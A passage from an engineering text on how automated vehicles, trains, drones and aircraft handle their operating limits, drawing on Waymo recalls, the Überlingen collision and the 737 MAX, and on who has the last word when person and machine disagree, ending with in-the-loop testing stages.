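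A car should usually narrow its behaviour before it reaches the edge of its domain, because stopping takes time. The stopping-distance formula used earlier gives a speed limit for any visibility V, if the car must be able to stop within the distance it can observe:

v = √(a²t² + 2aV) − at.

The table uses a delay t of 0.3 seconds and illustrative braking of 6 m/s² on a dry road and 3 m/s² on a wet one.

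| Visibility | Highest speed, dry road | Highest speed, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 105 km/h | 76 km/h |
| 40 m | 73 km/h | 53 km/h |
| 20 m | 50 km/h | 36 km/h |

If visibility fell below 20 m, the robotaxi in the example would have to seek a minimal risk condition. A stationary car is itself a hazard on a fast road in thick fog, so the software should ideally take an exit while visibility is still falling.

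Detecting a condition does not help if the response is too weak. In May 2026 Waymo reported a defect to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road might detect a potentially impassable flooded lane and slow down without stopping. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). As an interim remedy, Waymo made the domain smaller by tightening the weather limits on its service and updating its maps while its engineers worked on the cars' behaviour.

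### An outer loop around each control loop

In a car that lowers its speed limit in fog, an inner control loop holds the speed and an outer loop sets it. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (Baker, Wojcik and Phillips, 2025) proposes the same structure for spacecraft, with an outer "autonomy loop" around every control loop on board.

The main example is a motor that turns a satellite's solar panels towards the sun. The inner loop measures the current from the panels and adjusts their direction whenever the current drops. When the satellite passes into the Earth's shadow, the current drops whichever way the panels face, so the inner loop would keep turning them to no effect. The outer loop receives a message that the shadow is coming, or detects it with a sun sensor, and locks the panels in place. It returns control to the inner loop once the satellite is back in sunlight.

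The inner loop's sensors measure the plant, and the outer loop's sensors measure the environment. The outer loop combines those measurements with a goal from a higher level and messages from other parts of the spacecraft to set the target for the inner loop. The higher level can override the outer loop. For example, it can stop the panels from locking during an important observation. It could even let some solar cells burn out to complete a critical mission.

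Baker and colleagues use "environment" more loosely than this reference does. They treat the current through a circuit breaker as the environment, although it flows inside the spacecraft. By the definitions used here, the circuit breaker is an example of the machine correcting itself, while the shadow is an example of the surroundings limiting the machine.

Their paper argues for a design using simplified examples and reports no experiments. It concedes that many spacecraft already partly work this way. It also leaves open how to write requirements for so many small loops and how to test them together. The testing gap seems more serious, because loops that each work well alone can still conflict when several change their targets at once.

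### Why perception is the weak link

An outer loop can only be as reliable as its measurements. The maker of a traditional distance sensor can state that its error stays below 0.2 m, so a designer can add 0.2 m to the safety margin. A neural network that estimates distance from camera images has no such specification. It may work well on a clear day but miss a car in rain, and nobody knows exactly which conditions it works well in. If it estimates a gap of 30 m when the true gap is 20 m, even a perfectly verified safety filter will permit a speed that is safe only at 30 m.

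*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) presents a method that tries to correct such errors while the car drives. It builds on an existing idea, the perception contract, which gives for each true situation the set of estimates that the network might produce. A contract is valid if the network's estimates fall within the set and the controller keeps the car safe whichever of them it receives. Engineers can use a valid contract to prove in advance that the car will stay safe, but a moving car has only the network's estimate of its situation. The method therefore starts from that estimate and uses the contract to find the true situations that could have produced it.

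1. Before the car drives, the researchers record the true situation and the network's estimate many times, in varied weather.
2. They train a second neural network, of a type that also expresses its uncertainty, to give the range of true situations that could lie behind an estimate.
3. On the road, the first network might report a gap of 30 m. The second might return a range of 22 to 34 m (invented figures).
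4. A risk rule selects the most dangerous value, 22 m, and the ordinary controller acts on that.

The correction kept the car safe in 33 (73%) of 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which the uncorrected car broke its safety requirement. Those 33 drives took only 2.8% longer on average, which is encouraging because driving very slowly would also make a car safer.

Miao and colleagues attribute the failures in the other 12 scenarios to ranges that did not contain the true situation, so the correction failed where the training data was inadequate. Experts must also decide beforehand which factors, such as fog or lighting, the data should cover. The method usefully turns an unknown error into an estimated one, but it doesn't provide the firm error bound that a traditional sensor has.

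### Permission to move on a railway

A train travelling at 200 km/h and braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 2.2 km to stop, which is further than a driver or camera can usually see. Railways therefore let a train move only as far as the infrastructure has confirmed that the line is clear. In the European Train Control System (ETCS), this permission is called a movement authority, and on some lines the train receives it by radio.

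1. The train passes over a balise, a transponder between the rails, which gives it an exact reference point. It measures its distance from that point, mainly by counting wheel turns, and reports its position by radio.
2. The interlocking, the equipment that controls the points, sets a route for the train and locks the points. It also checks, using detectors on the track, that no other train occupies the route.
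3. A computer called the Radio Block Centre turns the route into a movement authority, which allows the train to travel to a stated place and no further. It sends this to the train with the speed limits and gradients on the way.
4. The computer on the train combines this information with the train's braking performance. It calculates the highest safe speed at every point, down to zero at the end of the authority.
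5. The driver, or automatic driving software, keeps the train below that speed. If the train goes too fast, the computer gives a warning and then brakes.
6. As the line ahead clears, the centre sends a longer authority, normally before the train has to slow down.

The train's position is uncertain too. The ETCS specifications allow an error of 5 m plus 5% of the distance since the last balise, so 1 km after a balise the train could be 55 m ahead of its measured position, and the computer assumes that it is. Miao and colleagues likewise act on the most dangerous value in a range, but a railway has a specified limit on the error and balises to reset it.

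Suppose a train at 200 km/h has authority to travel another 6 km when its radio fails. It needs 2.2 km to brake, plus about 0.3 km for five seconds of warning and brake build-up, so it can continue at full speed for 3.5 km, or about a minute. If the radio recovers in that minute, the passengers notice nothing. Otherwise the train brakes and stops before the end of its authority. Railways can also set a limit on radio silence, after which the train brakes at once.

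Silence is safe here because it prevents the authority from being extended, but it does not revoke the authority the train already holds. If a landslide blocks the line within those 6 km, somebody has to send an emergency stop message, which requires a working radio. The track detectors are designed to detect trains, so they may not register a fallen tree or a lorry on a level crossing.

### Geofences and traffic services for drones

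Engineers set boundaries for a drone in software because it has no track to confine it. A geofence is a set of coordinates, often with a height limit, that the drone compares with its position from satellite navigation. A drone that flies at 15 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 22.5 m to stop. Half a second of delay adds 7.5 m and a possible position error adds 5 m, so the drone should start to brake 35 m before the boundary.

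Designers choose whether a geofence limits the drone or only advises the pilot. In January 2025 DJI, the largest drone maker, stopped enforcing its no-fly zones in the United States and replaced them with warnings that a pilot can dismiss.

A stored map also can't show a rescue helicopter that took off two minutes ago. Traffic services for drones provide this live information. In the European version, U-space, an operator submits a planned route with times, and a service provider checks it against closed areas and other approved flights. The operator activates the approval just before take-off. During the flight, the drone reports its position and the provider sends information about nearby traffic. If the authorities close part of the airspace during the flight, the provider can change or withdraw the approval.

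What a drone should do when it loses a signal depends on which signal it loses.

| Signal lost | What still works | Usual response | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's command link | Navigation and geofence | Return home or land | The way home may cross a newly closed area |
| Traffic service | Navigation, geofence and command link | Keep to the approved route, or land | Nobody tells the drone about the helicopter |
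| Satellite position | Command link | Hold height, or land | The drone can drift across a boundary without detecting it |

A train can wait for hours at the end of the track it is cleared to use, but a drone has to land before its battery runs out. The drone therefore needs a safe place to land as well as a rule for stopping.

Automated cars in California must now respect temporary geofences too. Under rules that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) describes in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, emergency officials can close an area to automated vehicles during an incident. Cars inside must leave and no others may enter. *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the DMV approved the rules on 28 April 2026, partly because of a state law, Assembly Bill 1777. That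 law gives a company two minutes to direct its fleet away from the area. A car at 40 km/h covers 1.3 km in that time, so some cars may still enter a zone after officials have closed it.

A car that misses the California zone message drives on, whereas a train that misses its movement authority message eventually stops. Designers could make cars wait for permission at every junction, but one network fault could then block traffic across a city. A similar problem occurred on a smaller scale in San Francisco during the 2025 power cut, when some Waymo cars waited at dark signals for a person to confirm that they could go.

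### Safety that depends on other people

Even with sensors and permissions, it remains uncertain what other people around a machine will do next. Engineers deal with this by extending assume–guarantee reasoning from the machine's components to its surroundings, so the proof of safety depends on assumptions about what those people will do.

Suppose a car drives along a row of parked vehicles at 10 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 6 m/s². It stops in 11.3 m. An engineer can then prove the following:

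- **Assumption:** Nobody steps into the car's path less than 11.3 m ahead of it.
- **Guarantee:** The car stops before it reaches anyone who steps into its path.

If a child runs out 8 m ahead, the proof is still correct but doesn't cover this case. At 5 m/s the car would stop in 3.6 m, so the proof would cover it. Designers can therefore assume less about other people if the car drives more slowly, but they must still assume something while it is moving. An operational design domain is in effect a list of such assumptions, and monitoring the domain means checking the assumptions that sensors can measure.

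An automated car's assumptions about other drivers and the behaviour of those drivers affect each other. Suppose the car is travelling at 25 m/s when another car enters its lane ahead at 20 m/s. If the other car never brakes harder than 6 m/s², the automated car needs a gap of 26 m to be sure of stopping behind it. If the other car might brake at 8 m/s², it needs 35 m. The larger gap allows for harder braking, but on a busy freeway it encourages another driver to move in. The automated car then has to drop back to restore its gap, and yet another driver may take the new space.

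People also learn from how machines behave. If pedestrians discover that automated cars always yield, some will step out more readily than they would in front of a human driver. The cars' own behavior could then invalidate an assumption that engineers drew from years of ordinary traffic.

Problems also arise when two machines rely on each other. Two automated cars approaching a merge may each have a valid proof that it is safe provided the other yields. Neither proof guarantees that its own car will yield, so together they don't show that the merge is safe. The makers could agree that the merging car always gives way, which would guarantee what the other car's proof assumes. Such an agreement wouldn't bind a human driver, who may misjudge the gap or be looking at a phone.

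The surroundings also depend on how those moving through them behave. For example, a line of cones protects a road crew only if drivers understand it and stay out of the closed lane.

### Waymo's freeway incidents

In 2026 Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly broke that assumption. The spring dates below come from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). For the autumn, Rivers summarises the second recall filing, and *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) gives the DMV's statement. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives the dates of the two incidents that the DMV singled out.

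| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved its procedures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | A Waymo safety committee meets and restricts freeway driving again |
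| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway operations |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight further incidents involve closed freeway lanes |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
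| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents occur |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 vehicles over closed freeway lanes |

News reports date the return to freeways to late July, a month later than the filing does. None of the accounts explains the difference, but Waymo may have driven without passengers first.

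According to the filing, the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes steered into the closed lane because it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Better perception would help with the first problem but do little for the second, because a car may detect every cone and still give higher priority to avoiding something else.

The June software addressed both causes and made a car slow down when it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one, but eleven more incidents followed. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), NHTSA has also opened an inquiry into whether an earlier update failed to stop the cars from passing school buses, because most of the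 violations came after it.

The incident on Interstate 280, by contrast, involved a traffic break, in which police drive slowly across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. This works only if drivers understand what the police are doing. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. A cone detector would not have helped, because the only sign of the restriction was the way the police cars moved.

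The DMV concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Its spokesman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the incidents happened after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. To resume these operations, Waymo must show that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their operational design domain. Waymo also took its driverless cars off freeways in other states, where the DMV has no authority.

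For now, staying off freeways is also the recall's remedy. It removes a road type from the domain, so it works even if the software never learns to recognise a closed lane. But it makes some trips longer and moves driving to streets with more pedestrians and junctions, and some passengers will presumably drive themselves instead. Whether the change makes travel safer overall depends on how well Waymo's cars drive compared with people on each type of road.

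Waymo filed another recall on the same day, this one about how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. A car had followed an officer's directions, but a collision occurred after something blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped, so the car apparently moved off once it could no longer detect the signal, whereas a train would have waited for a new permission. Waymo had completed the software update for this fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

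### Can a safer car still be a hazard?

Waymo's main defence is its crash record. The company says that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, put these figures to Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT. Reimer replied that the software and vehicles keep changing, so miles from past years may be a poor guide to the safety of today's cars. He also thinks that matching human drivers is only a starting point, and that a growing service has "gotta be magnitudes safer".

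Reimer's point about changing software has some merit, but an 82% reduction over so many miles would be hard to dismiss. The more important limitation is that the figures average over all types of road. Waymo began offering freeway trips in California only in November 2025 and suspended them for part of 2026, so freeways probably account for a small share of the miles. The figures also end in June, before the autumn incidents.

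Waymo says that none of the eleven closed-lane incidents in the November recall caused a collision or injury, but eleven are too few to show that the risk is low. If each incident had the same independent 24% chance of a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no collisions in all eleven. The incidents were rare, at roughly one for every 260,000 Waymo trips in those weeks, although the rate per freeway trip must be higher. A company can therefore have an excellent average record and still expose road crews to a risk that barely affects the average. The DMV acted on that risk without waiting for a crash.

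### What it costs to rely on the surroundings

Infrastructure helps only where someone has paid for it and maintains it. The European Train Control System (ETCS) needs equipment on both the line and the train, so a fitted train gains little on an unequipped line. A fault in a shared service can also affect every machine that relies on it. For example, one faulty radio block centre can halt every train in its area.

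An attacker can exploit any channel that carries information into the machine. In August 2023, people in Poland forced about 20 trains to make emergency stops by transmitting the "radio stop" signal of an older railway radio system that had no encryption or authentication. No one was hurt, because the signal could only stop trains. A forged permission to proceed would be far more dangerous, so the European Train Control System (ETCS) authenticates its radio messages. Civilian satellite navigation signals are easier to imitate, and a drone that receives a false position may leave its permitted area while its geofence software still places it inside.

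The remaining effect of the surroundings is hard to estimate because it comes from conditions nobody listed. Miao and colleagues rely on experts to name the factors that affect perception. Baker and colleagues want an autonomy loop to cope with surprises, but their examples rely mostly on thresholds and fixed modes that someone has to write in advance. A longer list helps, and Waymo's engineers can now add traffic breaks and partly hidden police officers to theirs.

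A designer can also make the machine more cautious whenever its surroundings seem unfamiliar, even if it can't identify the cause. The June software did this in a limited way when it slowed a car that might be in a construction zone. But a car that slows sharply on a freeway for a possible hazard may surprise the driver behind it, whose safety depends on the traffic ahead behaving predictably.

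## Who prevails when person, machine and infrastructure disagree

Suppose a driver and an automatic steering system both detect a fallen branch in the middle of the road. The driver steers left, and the system steers right. Either manoeuvre would miss the branch, but if the car adds the two commands, they cancel out and the car drives straight into the branch.

Corrections can conflict only when a car has more than one source of them. Each correction may be safe only if no other source makes a different one at the same time, so designers who combine several sources have to decide beforehand which command the car follows.

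### Four possible rules

The simplest rule is that the person always wins. In many cars, a driver who presses the accelerator hard enough overrides the automatic brake. This rule lets the person act on things that no sensor detects, but it depends on the person being conscious, well informed and quick enough.

Under the opposite rule, the machine always overrides the person. A lift stays put while its doors are open, whichever button a passenger presses. This protects people from their own mistakes as long as the sensors are accurate.

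A third rule picks the most cautious command. If a driver asks for 100 km/h, the car's fog rule permits 70 and a roadside service permits 50, the car drives at 50, and nobody has to work out which source is right. Railways use this rule too, since a driver may stop a train before the end of its movement authority but may not go past that point. The rule works only when the commands lie on a single scale with a safe end, so it does not apply to a choice between left and right or between climbing and descending.

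Under the fourth rule, authority depends on the time left to act. The person decides while there is time, and the machine takes over at the last moment when its own manoeuvre would still work. The machine must be able to detect that moment, and the person must know when it has come.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots and a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Both aircraft carried TCAS, which interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, predicts their paths, and advises the crew to climb or descend if a collision threatens. The two systems coordinate so that one advises its crew to climb and the other advises its crew to descend.

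The crews thus had two sources of correction, TCAS on board and another on the ground. TCAS could only advise, so the pilots had to choose which to follow. The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation agency.

| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic | – |
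| 21:34:49 | – | – | Tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises "descend" | Pilot begins to descend as TCAS advises "climb" | – |
| 21:34:58 | Pilot begins to descend | – | – |
| 21:34:59 | – | Copilot points out the advice to climb. The captain answers, "He is guiding us down" | – |
| 21:35:03 | – | – | Repeats the instruction, then describes the traffic as being on the wrong side |
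| 21:35:10 | TCAS advises "increase descent" | – | – |
| 21:35:19 | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" | – | Does not hear the report |
| 21:35:24 | – | TCAS advises "increase climb" | – |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | – |

All 71 people died. Each aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet in the last 36 seconds. If only one had done so, they would have passed about that far apart.

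The Tupolev crew had reasons to follow the controller. He told them to descend seven seconds before TCAS gave its advice, so they had already started to descend, and he then repeated the instruction. Their manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions, although another passage prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice. The international rules left the choice to the pilot's judgement. BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not first told them to descend.

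The controller did not know that TCAS had issued any advice. He could find out only by radio, and the Boeing's captain was flying alone because his copilot had gone to the lavatory. The crew reported the advice 23 seconds after receiving it. By then the controller thought he had solved the problem and had turned to a third aircraft on another screen. He was working alone while a colleague rested, and technicians had switched off his main telephone system. Controllers in Karlsruhe had seen the conflict and tried eleven times to call him.

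This version of TCAS could reverse its advice if a crew went the wrong way, but only if, among other conditions, the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two were descending together. The designers set such conditions because frequent reversals would have made pilots lose trust in TCAS. BFU concluded that once the Tupolev began to descend against the advice, "the outcome was left to chance".

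### The priority rule

In October 2002, BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and national authorities gave TCAS precedence, according to Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023). The British version of the rule, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow an RA immediately unless this would endanger the aircraft, and forbids them to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They must tell the controller as soon as their workload allows. The controller must then not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict", and is not responsible for its separation from affected aircraft in the meantime.

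One reason for this rule is timing. BFU calculated that the controller should have told the Tupolev to descend no later than 21:33:49, 103 seconds before the collision, to preserve the required separation at a normal rate of descent. At high altitude, TCAS gives its advice about 35 seconds before the closest approach, when a controller's normal methods are already too slow.

TCAS also has better information than the controller at that stage. FlightGlobal reports that a controller's radar updates more slowly and is less accurate, particularly when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. The controller's screen in Zurich could not have shown the Boeing's descent until 21:35:12. The pilots couldn't tell which instruction was right by looking outside either, because it was dark and the aircraft were closing at about 360 metres per second. Even in daylight, a pilot may be watching the wrong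 aircraft. The European regulator EASA has warned that crews may read some manuals as permission to disregard TCAS based on what they see.

The rule still depends partly on the radio report that failed at Überlingen. BFU therefore recommended that aircraft send TCAS advice to controllers automatically.

### When the person is wrong, slow or unconscious

Pilots have continued to disobey TCAS. The aviation journalist David Learmount describes a Boeing 767 whose pilot ignored TCAS advice to descend and followed a controller's instruction to climb, while an Airbus A319 climbed on the advice of its own TCAS. The aircraft missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally.

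More often, pilots respond too weakly or too late. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* cites a study by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, which found that crews followed the advice correctly in only 58.7% of cases. In 29.8% they changed course too little, and in the remaining 11.5% they did nothing, overreacted or went the wrong way. When the advice was to climb or descend, they followed it correctly in 33.7% of cases.

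These figures may understate pilots' compliance. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) explains that pilots have five seconds to react, and that a level aircraft then needs 3.1 seconds of normal acceleration to reach the required rate of descent. Some pilots who responded correctly would therefore just miss the target in a check after eight seconds. But crews often failed to follow advice to climb or descend correctly even when the advice lasted longer than eight seconds. The study did not examine why, but it found that correct responses increased the vertical distance between the aircraft.

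A legal rule that the machine prevails is thus not enough if a person has to carry out its commands. Airbus now lets the autopilot carry out TCAS commands. The crew monitors the manoeuvre and can take over at any time, but in more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s, crews left the autopilot on in 91% of the cases in which TCAS issued a command. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)* reports that automation cut the response delay to no more than four seconds in trials of a similar link in Toulouse.

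Auto GCAS recovers an F-16 without waiting for the pilot's consent because an unconscious pilot cannot respond. Pilots can still interrupt a recovery, which is useful when they know it is a mistake. But a disoriented pilot who is sure the aircraft is upright might also interrupt a recovery that is needed.

### When the machine's data are false: the 737 MAX

Boeing added a program called MCAS to the 737 MAX to push the nose down if it rose too far. MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, which can overpower the elevator that pilots move with the control column. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

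On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. According to the Indonesian investigation report, KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the faulty sensor was the only source of data for MCAS, a system that Boeing had not disclosed to pilots.

1. MCAS received the false angle and moved the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds.
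2. The captain pressed the electric trim switch on his control column. This stopped MCAS and moved the stabiliser back.
3. Five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS received the same false angle and started again.

The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times and then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. If MCAS moves the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees each time and a pilot reverses only 1.5, the aircraft is 3 degrees further out of trim after three rounds. The Lion Air plane dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board (DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019)).

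The pilots had several ways to resist MCAS, each with a drawback.

| Pilot's action | Effect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pull back on the control column | Raises the nose with the elevator | Does not stop MCAS, although it stops other automatic nose-down trim |
| Press the electric trim switch | Stops MCAS and reverses its movement | MCAS can start again five seconds after release |
| Use the cutout switches | Stop MCAS for good | Also disable the electric trim switch |
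| Turn the trim wheel by hand | Moves the stabiliser without electric power | May be too stiff to turn at high speed |

The same aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight. The crew on that flight used the cutout switches and landed safely, but KNKT found that they recorded the defect incompletely and that nobody repaired it.

The second crash showed the limits of the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa. After MCAS pushed the nose down, the crew used the switches, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They restored electric power to the trim, and MCAS moved the stabiliser again. The crash killed all 157 people on board (SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*).

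Investigators disagreed about the crew's share of the blame. According to the flight-tracking service Flightradar24, the Ethiopian investigators named only the activation of MCAS as the probable cause. According to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also blamed the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and poor control of engine thrust. The NTSB (2022) published its comments itself because the Ethiopian report had left them out.

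Both accounts can be right. Lower thrust and longer trim inputs would have helped, so the pilots did have an override. But they had to diagnose the fault amid other alarms and take the right steps in the right order before the aircraft gained too much speed. Boeing had counted on pilots to correct an MCAS failure, but the software repeatedly undid their corrections.

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide for 20 months. Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both angle-of-attack sensors, as AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reported. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight. It now acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract with the control column.

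Two sensors can show that something is wrong but not which of them is at fault, so the new design leaves the decision to the pilots when the sensors disagree.

### Limits that a pilot cannot exceed

Airbus gives the machine more authority than Boeing does. On modern Airbus airliners, a computer interprets the pilot's sidestick movements. In normal operation, it will not bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees or raise the nose far enough to stall the wing, however far the pilot moves the stick. Boeing's 777 has softer limits. Its controls become heavier, but a pilot who applies enough force can exceed the limits.

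Hard limits are useful in an emergency. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and let the computer find the steepest safe climb. With soft limits, the pilot has to avoid both the mountain and a stall. But a pilot who needs to exceed a hard limit to avoid a crash cannot.

The Airbus A321 has three sensors that measure the angle of the wing to the air, and its computers reject one that disagrees with the other two, which works well when only one is faulty. In November 2014, two sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at the same angle during the climb out of Bilbao. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the captain stopped the descent, and he had to keep pulling on the stick to stay level. The crew eventually switched off part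 of the air data system, which put the computers into a mode without this stall protection.

So there was a way around even the hard limits, although it was not obvious. Airbus computers also remove the limits automatically when they detect unreliable data. On that flight they could not do so in time because the two incorrect sensor readings matched.

### When a robotaxi rejects advice

A robotaxi can overrule a remote helper. Waymo describes remote assistance as advice "which the system can decide to use or reject". This veto protects passengers and bystanders only if the car has evidence against the advice. It has such evidence when a cyclist blocks a suggested path, but it apparently had none in Austin, where it accepted the wrong answer about the school bus.

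The car may also reject good advice. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated that during the San Francisco power cut the cars might have rejected everything the assistants suggested. Waymo's explanation, a backlog of requests, fits the known facts better. But the deadlock Smith describes is possible in any design where people can only advise, and a car that rejects every suggestion may block the road until someone comes to move it. Designers therefore need a rule for what the car should do in a deadlock, such as moving to the kerb if the way is clear.

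### Which rule fits which situation

A rule for who has the last word only matters when person and machine disagree, so a designer needs to know who is more likely to be right in those cases, not just who makes fewer mistakes overall.

Suppose only one of two possible actions is safe. A person picks the unsafe one once in 100 cases, the machine once in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent. In 100,000 cases, they disagree 1,098 times. The machine is right in 999 of these and the person in 99, so the machine should prevail.

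If a sensor fails and the machine is wrong half the time, the person and the machine disagree in 50,000 of 100,000 cases, and the person is right in 49,500 of them. A machine that deserved priority on one flight should therefore lose it on the next if a sensor has failed. A good rule has to respond to signs of a fault, as the redesigned MCAS does when its sensors disagree.

Who should prevail also depends on how much harm each side's mistakes do. In the first example, the person is wrong about ten times as often as the machine when they disagree, but should still prevail if the machine's mistakes do more than ten times as much harm. This might be the case if the machine's action were irreversible and the person's mistake caused only a delay.

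| Rule | When it is defensible | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The person prevails | There is time to understand the problem, the person has information the machine lacks, and the override stays in force | The person is unconscious, misled or too slow |
| The machine prevails | A person would be too slow, independent sensors agree, and the action is brief and predictable | Several sensors share a fault, or the action repeats on false data |
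| The more cautious command prevails | All commands lie on one scale with a safe end | Stopping is dangerous, or the commands point in opposite directions |
| Authority depends on the time left | The machine can estimate the time well, and everyone knows when control changes hands | Someone keeps giving commands after the handover |

TCAS follows the last rule, with a narrow exception for danger to the aircraft. Controllers keep aircraft apart while there is time, then TCAS takes priority for less than a minute, and afterwards the controllers resume. This arrangement would be a poor model for a robotaxi waiting behind a removal van, because a person has time to look properly and waiting by mistake does little harm.

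Under any of these rules, each party has to know what the others are doing. The Zurich controller did not know that TCAS had told the Boeing to descend, and the Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed. People can also be mistaken about which of the machine's functions are active. Michalski and Drozdowski examined 122,068 airline flights over 14 days and found 696 on which TCAS was set to warn of traffic without advising the crew to climb or descend. They think most of these crews had selected the wrong mode. A crew may not notice this mistake because the display still shows surrounding traffic.

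## Testing with models, real hardware, people and surroundings in the loop

Engineers use tests to find conflicts between pilot and software before they cause accidents. Many of these tests also have names that end in "in the loop", but in a test the named part is either real or the part under study, and the rest is simulated. For example, a hardware-in-the-loop test connects a real onboard computer to a simulated car.

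These tests need a loop because a controller's output changes its next input. A tester can check a sorting program against a fixed set of lists, but each steering command changes what a car's camera records next, so a test of steering software has to produce a new image after every command.

### From a model to a whole vehicle

A company developing an automatic brake for a car can test it in four stages, each with more real parts than the one before.

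| Test | Real | Simulated | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing | Braking rule, computer, car, surroundings | A rule that brakes too late |
| Software-in-the-loop | The program | Computer, car, surroundings | Programming errors, such as mixed units |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The program and the brake computer | Car, surroundings | Slow calculation, faulty connections |
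| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The whole car | Traffic and pedestrians | Slow brakes, poor grip |

Herzner and Gonzalez-Arjona define a model-in-the-loop test as one that is purely virtual and need not run in real time. Engineers can use it to try thousands of braking rules before the final program exists.

A software-in-the-loop test runs the program itself, either on an office computer or on an emulator that imitates the car's computer chip. An office computer may run the program far faster than the car will, so engineers can learn little about timing from a test there.

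For a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers put the real brake computer on a bench and connect it to a second computer, the simulator. The simulator calculates the car's movement, sends imitation sensor signals and reads the brake command, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times a second. The test might reveal that the brake computer takes 40 milliseconds to respond when it is busy, instead of the intended 10. At 25 m/s, the car would travel an extra 0.75 m before braking. The simulator must also run in real time. If it needs 2 milliseconds to calculate 1 millisecond of movement, the engineers must simplify the model or pause the brake computer between steps, and pausing can hide the timing problems the test is meant to find.

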